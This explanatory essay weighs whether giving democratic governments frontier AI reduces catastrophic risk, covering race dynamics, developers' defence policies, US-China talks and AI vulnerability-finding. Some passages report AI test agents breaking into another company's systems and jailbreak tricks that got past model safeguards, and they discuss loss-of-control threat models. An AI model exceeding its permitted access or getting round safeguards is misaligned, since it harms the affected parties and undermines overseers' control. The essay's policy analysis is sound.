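# Does giving democratic governments frontier AI reduce catastrophic risk?

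## What is the argument, and who makes it?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. These models write software, summarise documents and carry out long tasks on a computer, and a hospital, a bank or an air force can use the same model. A few companies build them, including the American firms OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Since 2024 all four have either opened their models to American defence and intelligence work or dropped rules that prevented it. They gave broadly the same reason, that the world is safer if democracies have the strongest AI.

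Catastrophic risk is the chance of mass death, loss of human control over AI, or lasting tyranny. One policy can lower some of these risks and raise others. Giving a democratic army better AI might make conquest by a dictator less likely, but it might also make it easier for an elected leader to become a dictator. A hurried race to build that AI might raise the odds that nobody controls it. The question is therefore whether the policy reduces the total risk.

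Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, described the best-known plan of this kind, the "entente strategy", in *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024). He credits the name to a then-forthcoming paper from RAND, an American policy research institute. In the plan, a coalition of democracies gains a clear lead in powerful AI by securing the supply chain, building fast, and keeping advanced chips and chip-making machines away from its adversaries. It then uses that lead to achieve military superiority, while offering a share in AI's benefits to any country that backs it, much as the American "Atoms for Peace" programme of the 1950s offered civilian nuclear technology. Amodei hopes that the holdouts will eventually find it better to accept the offer than to compete, and that the result could be an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of the moment when the Soviet Union fell and democracies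 had the upper hand.

### Five premises

Nobody in the industry has published the argument as a numbered proof. Pieced together from the developers' essays and policy papers, it goes like this:

1. Powerful AI will decide military and political power.
2. An autocracy that led in AI would entrench repression, and might spread it.
3. Democracies can prevent this only with comparable AI of their own.
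4. Government use of AI also improves defence against attack and oversight of the technology.
5. Laws, contracts and technical safeguards can limit abuse at home.

The claim about military power is a forecast. By "powerful AI" Amodei means a model that outperforms Nobel laureates in most fields, works alone for days or weeks, and runs as millions of copies at ten to a hundred times human speed. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) he imagines a country with 100 million such workers assigning ten million each to military strategy, drone manufacture, weapons research and so on. He writes that a nation three years behind could be like medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War.

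Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, uses the Gulf War to show how decisive a technological lead can be in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024). Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, but a coalition with weapons some 20 to 30 years more advanced destroyed it in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 3,000 or more. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, so that a lead of one to three years would be as decisive as the coalition's. The Gulf War is decent evidence that a gap of decades wins wars, but it isn't evidence for the disputed claim that AI will open such a gap in two years.

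Dictators need people to carry out their orders, and people sometimes refuse. Amodei argues in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) that AI removes this limit, which would make repression last. Aschenbrenner similarly argues that robotic police and soldiers loyal to one leader would end coups and popular revolts. Both are mainly concerned with China, and Amodei notes that it already uses AI surveillance to repress the Uyghurs.

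*AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination*, a critique of Amodei first published in the magazine *Current Affairs*, objects that "autocratic" describes how a state treats its own people, and that a state must be aggressive to threaten others. This is a fair objection to using Chinese repression to justify American rearmament. It does not refute the rest of the premise, because permanent tyranny over a country of China's size is a catastrophe whether or not it spreads.

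Amodei considers two ways democracies might defend themselves without comparable AI, and rejects both. Nuclear deterrence might fail because AI could help locate submarines or blind the satellites that detect launches, or because a takeover through propaganda and surveillance would never offer a clear moment for a nuclear response. Countermeasures such as defensive drones would need AI as good as the attacker's. He adds that each generation of AI helps build the next, so a leader's advantage may become permanent. But he also grants that a balance of power could leave every bloc free to repress its own people, as in *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. Parity therefore protects the democracies but does little for people living under autocracies. To help them, the coalition would need predominance, which goes well beyond premise 3.

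OpenAI's *Principles for National Security Partnerships* (July 2026) states the premise about defence and oversight most clearly. "Democratic accountability requires democratic capacity", the company writes, arguing that a government without access to powerful AI, or without an understanding of it, can neither regulate it well nor defend itself against attackers who have it.

### Two claims and two kinds of access

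The premises support two conclusions, which developers often state together. The lead claim is that the world is safer if democracies develop the strongest AI first. The supply claim is that the world is safer if developers give that AI to democratic militaries and intelligence agencies.

A person can accept the lead claim and reject the supply claim. Google came close to this position from 2018 to early 2025, when it competed in AI research but publicly pledged not to use AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms. The reverse position is also coherent, because a government under cyberattack may need good AI this year even if a race for overall dominance makes everyone less safe.

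Access also comes in two kinds. With testing access, a government evaluates a model, for example by checking before release whether it helps people make biological weapons. With operational access, a government uses the model in its own work, including classified work. Testing access alone does not let an agency use a model for tasks such as sorting intercepted phone calls, and an agency may use a model every day without ever having tested it properly.

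The distinction between testing access and operational access matters because the developers' reasons do not all support both. The argument that governments must understand AI in order to regulate it supports testing access. Operational access requires the separate argument about defence, and it covers a wide range of arrangements with very different dangers. OpenAI's *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026) lists cyber-defence arrangements with Australia, Japan, France, Germany and several others, a British partnership that includes testing and evaluation, and existing work with the US Department of War.

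AI models can be tested without involving a security agency. Amodei's June 2026 proposal would require developers of the largest models to submit to outside tests in four areas: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. Authorised private bodies could run the tests, and the government could block a release based on the results.

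### How the developers came to make it

Aschenbrenner made the claim about a lead first, arguing in 2024 that the "free world" had to win the race to superintelligence, partly because a comfortable lead would leave time to slow down for safety. That July, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called for "democratic AI" to defeat "authoritarian AI" (Ma, 2024, *Sam Altman issues call to arms to ensure ‘democratic AI’*). Amodei's entente essay followed in October.

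On 24 October 2024, the day the White House issued a national security memorandum on AI, OpenAI (2024) said that democracies should keep the lead in AI and that countries sharing their values should learn how it can protect people and deter adversaries. It gave mild examples, such as cyber defence with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, paperwork at the US Agency for International Development, and bioscience at Los Alamos National Laboratory. OpenAI's usage rules still prohibited using its technology to harm people, destroy property or develop weapons.

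By July 2026, OpenAI had loosened its limits on military use. Its new principles do not categorically exclude offensive military operations. They subject systems that help select targets to "heightened scrutiny", whereas the older rules seem to have prohibited them. The company attributes the change to better AI, better safeguards and a worse threat environment.

Meta's Llama models, by contrast, are open, meaning that anyone can download them, though Mobile World Live noted that the licence barred military and espionage uses. In November 2024 Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, announced that American national-security agencies and their contractors could now use Llama, and named Lockheed Martin, Palantir and Anduril among the partners. Another partner, Scale AI, was adapting it for planning operations and finding adversaries' vulnerabilities. Clegg (2024) argued in *Open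 Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI* that the world will settle on an open standard for AI, as it did with the Linux operating system, and that an American standard would be better than a Chinese one.

This conflicts with the entente strategy. Amodei wants to deny adversaries the means of building powerful AI, while Meta was offering the finished model to anyone with an internet connection. Llama may have helped American influence, but it could not give the Pentagon a model that Beijing lacked. Anthropic, whose Claude models cannot be downloaded, also changed its policy at about the same time and offered them to US intelligence and defence agencies, according to *Big AI Pursues Military Contracts*.

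Google followed on 4 February 2025, when it removed its pledges on weapons and surveillance. In the accompanying post, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and James Manyika gave the reason that "democracies should lead in AI development" (Fortune, 2025). This is the lead claim, but justifying the change also requires the supply claim, because a company can agree that democracies should be ahead without agreeing to build weapons for them.

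The companies also have money at stake. The Decoder reports that critics of Anthropic point to its $200 million Pentagon contract and its partnership with Palantir, a data-analysis firm that helps the US immigration service track migrants. Meta gives Llama away, but Meyer (2024), in *Meta’s military push is as much about the battle for open-source AI*, saw a commercial motive as well as a patriotic one.

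This means a developer's assurance that government use is beneficial and that abuse can be contained deserves less weight than outside evidence for the same claims. The argument could still be true, and some of what Amodei asks for would burden his company, above all a government power to block its releases. Export controls on chips are a weaker example because they also hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors.

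### What Amodei already concedes

The critics' main worry appears in Amodei's own essays. *Machines of Loving Grace* says he sees no strong reason to expect AI to inherently favour democracy, since it can improve propaganda and surveillance, which are tools of autocrats. *The Adolescence of Technology* ranks democracies that compete in AI second among the actors to fear, after the Chinese Communist Party. Democracies have safeguards against turning armies and spies on their own citizens. In the United States these include the Fourth Amendment, which restricts searches, and the Posse Comitatus Act, which restricts the use of soldiers as police. Amodei warns that a government might get round such safeguards because AI tools need so few people to run them, and adds that some democracies' safeguards are already eroding. He compares armed democracies to an immune system, which is necessary but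 can attack the body. He therefore advises arming them "carefully and within limits".

His rule is that AI should serve national defence "in all ways except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries". He therefore rejects mass surveillance of a country's own population and mass propaganda altogether. He considers fully autonomous weapons and AI advice on strategy harder cases, because a democracy may need them to defend itself, and he asks for extreme care in their use. He most fears having too few "fingers on the button", so that a handful of people could command a drone army without needing anyone else's cooperation.

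The rule is attractive as a statement of values but loose as a test. Autocracies also use computers for logistics and intelligence, and the rule does not specify who decides which resemblances count. Existing law will not always prohibit dangerous uses either. Amodei's example is a government that records every conversation held in public places. This would probably be constitutional in the United States, and it would once have been harmless in practice because nobody could have sorted through the recordings. AI could transcribe them all and work out who is loyal.

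His June 2026 essay proposes some of the missing law. He would give courts and legislatures oversight of autonomous weapons, perhaps through an off switch controlled by judges or a legal review panel, and ban the weapons' domestic use. He would stop agencies from buying in bulk the personal data that people give to private companies. He would also give anyone facing government action a right to AI as capable as the government's own. These are good proposals, but they are not yet law, and he published them about a year and a half after Anthropic first offered Claude to the agencies they are meant to restrain. For now, the limits consist largely of older law and the terms of developers' contracts, and Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon put those terms under strain.

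OpenAI makes the same concession in its July 2026 principles, writing that "putting powerful AI in the hands of any government risks concentrating power". It refuses to support mass domestic surveillance, high-stakes decisions without human judgment, and uses that evade the law or oversight, and says it may suspend or end a partnership. In August it promised $5 million in training, technical support and credits for the public bodies that oversee national-security agencies (*Strengthening democratic oversight in national security*, 2026). So the leading developers accept that supplying even democratic governments is dangerous, but claim that the danger is manageable.

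### The central objection

Some critics reject the race itself and dispute the lead claim. In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, the physicist Max Tegmark calls the entente strategy fundamentally flawed and contrary to American security interests, regardless of one's ethics. The *Current Affairs* critique invokes the security dilemma, in which one state's defensive measures look to its rival like preparations for attack, so the rival arms too.

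The more awkward objection for the developers applies even if AI is as powerful as Amodei and Aschenbrenner expect and a Chinese lead would be a disaster. The AI still goes to a president or prime minister, a defence ministry and some intelligence services, rather than to the democracy as a whole. Courts, legislatures, newspapers and elections exist to restrain that part of the state, but those institutions receive far less of the technology, or none.

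They have also been helped by the fact that large abuses need thousands of soldiers, analysts and clerks, any of whom may refuse, resign or talk to a journalist. Amodei uses this fact to explain why AI would make dictatorship worse. The same reasoning applies to elected governments, because a machine that does not refuse orders will not refuse those of an elected leader. The stronger the developers' case for AI's military power (premise 1), the worse the outcome if the limits at home fail (premise 5).

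*Liberty by Design* warns that automating the military and the executive without also strengthening the checks on them could give leaders so much power that citizens never regain their freedom. It proposes doing both at once, and it still wants the United States to stay ahead of China, so a person can raise this objection while fully accepting the lead claim. Aschenbrenner spends very little time on the objection. He writes that anyone holding such power would struggle to resist the temptation to crush dissent, then hopes that Americans can rely on "the wisdom of the Framers". But the Framers divided power among people who could refuse one another, and an army of obedient machines under one commander is a poor fit for that design.

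Amodei answers that he sees no way to defeat autocracies armed with AI other than giving democracies AI too. This is a reply to people who think democracies should not have it, but a weaker one to people who want the surveillance law in place, and judges able to shut the systems off, before agencies receive them.

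## Does a lead over autocracies make AI development safer?

Part of the argument for a lead over autocracies is about who ends up with power, and that part depends on how bad a Chinese lead would be. Another part is that a wide gap between the leader and the runner-up would make accidents less likely, because the leader would have time to be careful.

Safety work takes time because a developer testing whether a new model would help people make a biological weapon has to hold the model back during the tests, and for longer if they go badly. Three months of testing would leave most of a two-year lead over the nearest rival intact, but would erase a two-month lead. A rival that knows this has a reason to skip its own tests and try to overtake. The leader then has a reason to shorten its tests, so both can end up less careful than they would like, even if neither is reckless.

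A lead might also help in negotiations. A country that is far ahead can offer to slow down without much fear that its rival will cheat and overtake it, and a rival that is far behind has more to gain from a deal that includes a share of the technology.

All of this assumes that the leader wants to use its lead for safety, and doing so shortens the lead. A developer that is 18 months ahead and stops for six months is 12 months ahead afterwards. The entente strategy also needs the lead for military superiority, so a coalition that slows down for safety has less of its lead left for deterrence.

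### Anthropic's two scenarios

The fullest recent version of the argument is Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026), which describes two possible futures. In the good one, the US tightens its controls on chips, and by 2028 American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones, with the lead growing. The only labs at the frontier are a few American ones. China takes until 2029 or 2030 to match a breakthrough they make in 2028, and democracies use that time to set the rules. In the bad one, Chinese labs are only a few months behind. China adopts AI in its army and economy faster than the US does, and much of the developing world chooses cheap Chinese models running in Chinese-built data centres.

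The hope of reaching the good future depends on "compute", the computing power used to train and run models. Anthropic cites a forecast, based on company plans, that Huawei will produce only 4% as much compute as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. It also cites a study estimating that if the United States strengthened its restrictions, it would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector.

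The gap between the models is much smaller. Anthropic estimates that the American lead is "at least several months", though it says such estimates are uncertain. Its target would therefore probably mean at least doubling the present gap. Open models provide another rough measure. In September 2026 Xiaomi said that its best open model scored 46 on the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm. The firm gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 a score of 58. Nobody can reliably convert that 12-point difference into months, and open models may understate what China has because Chinese labs have begun to keep their best models private.

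America has a large advantage in chips but only a small lead in models, which Anthropic attributes to two workarounds. The first is that Chinese firms smuggle American chips or rent them in foreign data centres. In one smuggling case, prosecutors charged three people with diverting servers worth $2.5 billion. The second is that Chinese firms copy American models through "distillation", using fake accounts to collect a model's answers in bulk and then training a new model on them.

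If this explanation is right, better enforcement could widen the gap. The US government has since acted on part of the problem. According to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, a rule announced on 16 November 2026 requires licences for shipments of advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, to stop Chinese firms from using them there. Distillation will be harder to stop, because when a developer sells access to its best model, rivals can use that access to copy it.

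Anthropic also argues that Chinese labs are less careful. Only 3 of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. This is a good reason to prefer that American labs reach a dangerous capability first, but a weaker reason to expect their lead to remove the danger, since a poorly guarded model with the same capability would still arrive 12 months after theirs if the lead were 12 months.

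### A model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, turned the reasoning about close races into a small mathematical model. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. The main quantities are:

- Capability, *c*: how good a team is at building AI. Each team draws its capability at random from between 0 and a maximum, *µ*. When *µ* is large, skill matters more than willingness to take risks.
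- Safety, *s*: how many precautions a team takes, from 0 (none) to 1 (all of them). This is also the probability that the AI works as intended if the team wins.
- Enmity, *e*: how much a team minds losing. At 0 it does not care who wins, and at 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.
- The lead, *Δ*: the gap in capability between the top two teams.

A team's score is *c − s*, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. Each team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − *e*, and a disaster at 0.

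Suppose that everyone knows everyone else's capability, and that the leader chooses safety level *s*. The runner-up can overtake only by cutting its own safety below *s − Δ*, so winning is worth at most *s − Δ* to it. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is *s*(1 − *e*), where *s* is the chance that the leader's AI works and 1 − *e* is the value to the runner-up of a rival's success. Overtaking is therefore not worthwhile when *s − Δ ≤ s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s ≤ Δ/e*. The highest safety level the leader can choose without giving the runner-up a reason to overtake is *Δ/e*, capped at 1.

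Suppose two bitter rivals have an enmity of 1 and one leads by 0.2. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, the runner-up could win with a level just under 0.3. The runner-up would accept the resulting 70% chance of disaster because it thinks losing is as bad as a disaster. The leader would have to lower its own safety level in response, and the cuts would continue until the leader reached 0.2, where the runner-up could catch up only by abandoning safety altogether. The leader then wins, with an 80% chance of disaster.

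The same formula gives the chance of disaster for other leads and levels of enmity:

| Lead | Enmity 1 | Enmity 0.5 | Enmity 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 80% | 60% |
| 0.2 | 80% | 60% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A bigger lead reduces risk in the model, sometimes by a lot, but halving the enmity has the same effect as doubling the lead. A policy that doubled the lead from 0.2 to 0.4 but also raised enmity from 0.5 to 1 would leave the chance of disaster at 60%. Once the lead is as large as the enmity, widening it further adds no safety.

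The lead in the formula is also the gap between the top two teams, whatever their nationality. In Anthropic's good scenario every frontier lab is American, so the leader's closest rival is another American company. If Anthropic were two years ahead of every lab in China but only two weeks ahead of OpenAI, it would still be in a close race. American firms may mind losing to each other less than losing to China, which would help. But the national lead would give them time only if they agreed on a pace or a government imposed one.

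More competitors raise the risk. With *µ* and enmity both at 1 and public information, the average chance of disaster is 67% with two teams and 83% with five. Knowing about capabilities can also raise the risk. If two such teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, the chance falls to 50%, because neither can tell that it is behind and needs to take more risks to win.

None of these percentages is a forecast, because nobody knows how to measure enmity or convert months into units of capability. Armstrong and colleagues also leave out theft, sabotage and the possibility that a team might raise its capability by buying more chips. They assume a single winner and a finishing line, whereas Anthropic expects an ongoing contest in which the leader would have to find time for caution repeatedly. Still, the model shows that the simple version of the lead claim is incomplete,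 because the effect of a lead depends on how the policy affects the rival's fears and on who is in second place.

### If nobody can control the result

Armstrong and colleagues assume that a team which takes every precaution will succeed. Max Tegmark denies this in *The Hopium Wars*, his essay against the entente. He distinguishes an arms race, which leaves the winner better off than the loser, from a "suicide race", which both sides lose if either one finishes. He thinks AI that matches people at essentially all cognitive tasks will probably arrive before anyone knows how to control it. He argues that most safety work trains models not to say bad things, which is different from training them not to have bad goals. If he is right, it makes no difference whether the first lab to finish is in a democracy or an autocracy.

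A lead over autocracies gives developers more time to work out how to control AI. A lead of 12 to 24 months helps most if control is difficult but achievable with a year or two of hard work. But Tegmark says it would be worth waiting "another couple of decades", and nobody is proposing a 20-year lead.

Tegmark instead proposes that each country develop "tool AI", AI that people can control and use for particular goals, and require safety standards like those for drugs and aircraft. Developers of more powerful systems would have to show in numbers that they were safe, as makers of jet engines already do. He expects both the United States and China to adopt such rules out of self-interest and then coordinate them.

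Tegmark's plan for stopping the race is less convincing than his critique of racing. A country that certifies unsafe aircraft mostly endangers its own passengers, whereas a government that secretly relaxed its AI rules might hope for a military advantage. Tegmark would answer that uncontrollable AI gives nobody an advantage, and that answer holds if both governments believe it. But if one government thinks control is likely and the other thinks it is hopeless, the more optimistic one will put pressure on the standards. A lead does not solve the verification problem either.

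### How the rival responds

Tegmark also says that if the West pursues the entente, China will almost certainly race too. This is the security dilemma that the *Current Affairs* critique raised. Chip controls create this dilemma because they look defensive in Washington but look to Beijing like an attempt to keep China permanently behind in a technology that the United States expects to decide wars. Amodei's hope for an "eternal 1991" would not reassure China's communist government either, since the Soviet Union collapsed that year.

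Anthropic answers that China was already competing. Beijing launched its major chip programmes years before the export controls, and its military strategists see AI as their way to overtake the American army. This is good evidence that American restraint alone would not end the competition. But American pressure could still affect its intensity, which the model suggests matters as much as the lead. After the November chip rule, China's commerce ministry said it was strongly dissatisfied and warned of countermeasures, according to HeadTopics.

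A rival that expects to lose can also attack the leader. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that states will try to stop another state from building AI that could dominate them. They could hack the training run or, in the extreme case, bomb the data centre. The paper calls the resulting standoff "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", by analogy with nuclear deterrence. This complicates the claim that a lead makes AI development safer, since a growing lead of two years gives a rival more reason to attack than an uncertain lead of a few months.

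The threat of sabotage could be stabilising, as its proponents hope. If each side knows that a grab for dominance would provoke sabotage, neither has much reason to try. But the analogy with nuclear weapons is imperfect. A missile launch is a clear event, whereas a government might struggle to tell a training run that threatens its survival from an ordinary commercial one. It could strike too early or too late. Sabotage is therefore better treated as a risk of seeking a very large lead than as a way to keep the race safe.

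Some critics suspect that the argument for a lead exists to help AI companies. *The Hopium Wars* compares the argument for scaling quickly to tobacco and oil firms' arguments against regulation. Anthropic's recommendations in May do suit its business. Besides chip controls, it asked for action against firms that copy its models and for government promotion of American AI abroad. But in 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman at an Oxford institute concluded that larger leads were safer, so the claim does not depend on the companies' honesty. The three academics also recommended building trust, sharing technology and merging projects, which get far less space in Anthropic's paper.

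### Have developers spent their lead on safety?

A lead reduces accidents only if someone uses it to slow down, and the record for 2026 is mixed. In February Anthropic removed from its safety policy the pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy applies the reasoning about close races, and the competitor could just as easily be American as Chinese.

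That summer, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. In August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in part of the training of its latest models. OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* that it also kept its largest planned training run of that kind on hold until 28 August. Anthropic said at the end of August that it had paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. In September, after another incident, OpenAI said it would stop all other training of its most capable models until it was confident in additional safeguards, the Associated Press reported. Reuters reported that OpenAI also shelved the October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra.

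These pauses count against the most pessimistic view of racing. Two leading developers stopped some of their work even though Chinese labs were only months behind and other American labs were closer still. But accidents prompted the longest stops, and those with a known length lasted weeks. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, six days after it lifted the hold on its largest run. The pauses look more like reactions to accidents than like a leader's advance decision to use six months of its lead for safety research.

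Amodei called for more deliberate AI development in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay published on 12 September. ANI, an Indian news agency, reported that he proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed only to the first step, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

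The national lead would become useful if American developers agreed on a pace, which neither company could arrange alone. They could then behave more like a single team, and their closest rival would be a Chinese lab several months behind. Without such an agreement, each firm has to keep watching the others. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, implied a few days later that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary. President Trump, whose government was supposed to benefit from the lead, said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", although the developers who had warned about racing were by then asking for coordination.

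### Talks with China

The claim that a lead brings bargaining power can be compared with the talks held so far. In September 2026 the US and Chinese governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to open a channel for reporting incidents to each other. ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which are nearly identical except that the White House uses Trump's preferred term, "Super Intelligence", and Beijing uses "AI".

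Before the two presidents met again in Shenzhen in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides aimed to prevent misunderstandings, share good practice in testing advanced models, keep human judgment in control and alert each other to serious incidents (Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*). After the meeting on 19 November, Bessent said the presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions (quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026)).

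These are useful promises. An incident channel could stop one side from mistaking an AI accident for an attack, which would directly reduce the risk of war. But neither government agreed to slow down, limit the size of training runs or let the other inspect its data centres. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that on the same day Trump told the Asia-Pacific leaders' meeting that the United States opposed global AI regulation.

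Anthropic had written that the prospects for engagement are best when the United States has a large advantage. The two governments began talking when the US lead was several months, so modest cooperation evidently does not need a lead of two years. Defenders of the claim could answer that the talks are shallow because the lead is small, but nobody has tested that. A larger lead might not deepen the talks, because if China were two years behind, it might see a proposal to slow down together as an attempt to keep it in second place. The Shenzhen meeting went ahead three days after the chip rule, which suggests that pressure and limited cooperation can coexist, but it doesn't show that pressure would produce an agreement on the pace of AI development.

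### Do allies share the lead?

The entente strategy is meant to give a coalition of democracies a lead, but American companies develop most of the frontier models and the American government can decide who uses them. On 12 June 2026 it restricted access to two of them without warning. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the order cited national security. It barred all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees, from the company's newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

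The order made no exception for allies such as Canada, France, Germany, Britain, Japan and Italy, according to The News International's *Why did Trump just cut allied nations off from Anthropic AI?* (2026). Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before its launch, according to Verdict's *Anthropic suspends Fable 5, Mythos 5 access for foreign nationals*. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, said the decision showed "how irrelevant most other countries have become to AI policy", as quoted in WinBuzzer's *U.S. Order Forces Anthropic to Suspend Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026).

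A more charitable reading is that the restrictions were a temporary suspension over a security problem. The government was worried about a method of bypassing Fable 5's safeguards, and it lifted the restrictions after Anthropic trained a filter that, the company said, blocked the behaviour in more than 99% of cases (The Coffman Chronicle's *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 Access After Trump Administration Drops AI Controls* gives the figure). On this reading, the episode shows that a government can halt a model quickly when it thinks the model is unsafe. Anthropic disputed the government's reason, saying that the weakness was narrow and that other public models could find similar flaws. Restricting access by nationality was also a strange response if bypassed safeguards were the danger, since an American could use the same method.

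Allies have access to American models at the discretion of the American executive, so the condition of American democracy is their problem too. Governments, banks and companies in allied countries had spent a long time building Anthropic's models into their work, and critics warned that they might now develop their own, according to Realtid's *Trumps stopp av Anthropic chockar hela branschen*. That would make allies less dependent on Washington, but it would also add teams to the race, which usually increases risk in Armstrong and colleagues' model.

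## Does giving governments frontier AI improve defence against cyber and biological attack?

Most software contains vulnerabilities, which are mistakes that an attacker could use to break in. A defender who finds one can remove it with an update called a patch. If defenders get an AI that is good at finding vulnerabilities, and attackers get nothing similar until several months later, defenders can remove many of the vulnerabilities that attackers would have used. This benefit, known as defensive uplift, requires both a head start and enough people to fix what the AI finds.

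The same AI can also help attackers, so its overall effect depends on whether it makes attack or defence easier, which security researchers call the offence-defence balance. Attackers need only one way in, but defenders control the software, so they can search all of its code and release a single patch that protects everyone who installs it.

Anthropic tried to give defenders a head start in April 2026. Its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was unusually good at finding vulnerabilities and turning them into working attacks, so the company kept it from the public and launched Project Glasswing to give selected defenders access. The partners included Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft and the security firm CrowdStrike, and Anthropic gave access to more than 40 other organisations. In June the company added about 150 more in over 15 countries, including providers of power, water and healthcare,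 according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

### What the defenders fixed

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the project's first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities by late May. Cloudflare, which carries much of the internet's traffic, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Security researchers usually give people up to 90 days to fix a vulnerability before publishing it, so outsiders could not check most of these numbers.

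Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, has published much more. It used an earlier Claude model to fix 22 security bugs in one version of Firefox, then used Mythos Preview to fix 271 in Firefox 150. The security writer Bruce Schneier called this "an extraordinary number" (Schneier (2026), in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*). Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* rates 180 of the 271 as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, including those found in other ways, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025.

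This is strong evidence that AI can help defenders, but the jump from 22 to 271 can't be credited to the new model alone, because between the two efforts Mozilla built a system that runs many AI searches in parallel and tests each suspected bug. A high-severity bug is also less dangerous than it sounds, because an attacker usually needs to combine several to take over Firefox. Mozilla's logs show the AI repeatedly trying one type of attack and failing because engineers had already redesigned that part of the browser after earlier bug reports.

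Bobby Holley, Firefox's chief technology officer, thinks the supply of bugs is "finite" and that defenders can "finally find them all", according to The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos*. Mozilla had not seen the AI find any bug that an elite human researcher could not have found. If that continues, AI mostly makes a rare skill widely available, and defenders could eventually run out of bugs to fix. This is plausible for a browser with a full-time security team and automatic updates, but much less so for an old hospital scanner whose manufacturer no longer issues updates.

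### Finding is faster than fixing

More than 100 people contributed code to Mozilla's effort. Many other important programs are open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and whose maintainers are often volunteers. Anthropic has been scanning these projects itself and reporting what it finds. Alan Coopersmith, a software engineer, recorded the company's May figures on a security mailing list (Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*), and Anthropic (2026) published newer ones in November:

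| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Open-source projects | 281 | 680 |
| Vulnerabilities reported | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to have a patch | 97 | 629 |
| No known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Maintainers patched about 100 vulnerabilities a month between those dates, while Anthropic reported more than 600 a month. At that rate of patching, they would need nearly four years to clear the backlog even if Anthropic reported no more. But in June Anthropic expected many other developers to have models as capable as Mythos within 6 to 12 months, and warned that those developers might release them without good safeguards.

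The backlog is probably smaller than it looks. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports without an outside check, so some will be false alarms, and maintainers sometimes fix a bug without announcing it. But the table leaves out most of the 37,966 possible vulnerabilities that Claude models had flagged by November, because nobody had yet reported them to a maintainer.

Outsiders also doubt some of Anthropic's numbers. Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a firm that sells information about vulnerabilities, checked them about five months into the project (Garrity 2026, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*). Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 patches, but its detailed ledger listed only 202. Of the vulnerabilities that both Claude and a project's maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, and the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Schneier complains in *Anthropic’s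 Project Glasswing Update* that almost none of the vulnerabilities had a patch and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it. Schneier also denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding vulnerabilities.

Anthropic blames the shortage of patches partly on a shortage of people. It wrote that a serious bug takes two weeks to patch on average, and that some maintainers had asked it to slow down. Businesses fixing their own code moved much faster, using Claude Opus 4.7, a publicly available model, to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. Paying more maintainers might therefore improve the security of open-source software more than giving another organisation a better model for finding bugs.

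A patch protects only the systems it is installed on. A hospital might delay an update for weeks to check that its equipment will still work, and meanwhile the published patch can alert attackers to the weakness. Many Glasswing partners now use AI to help write and test patches, but a hospital still has to decide to take its systems offline to install them.

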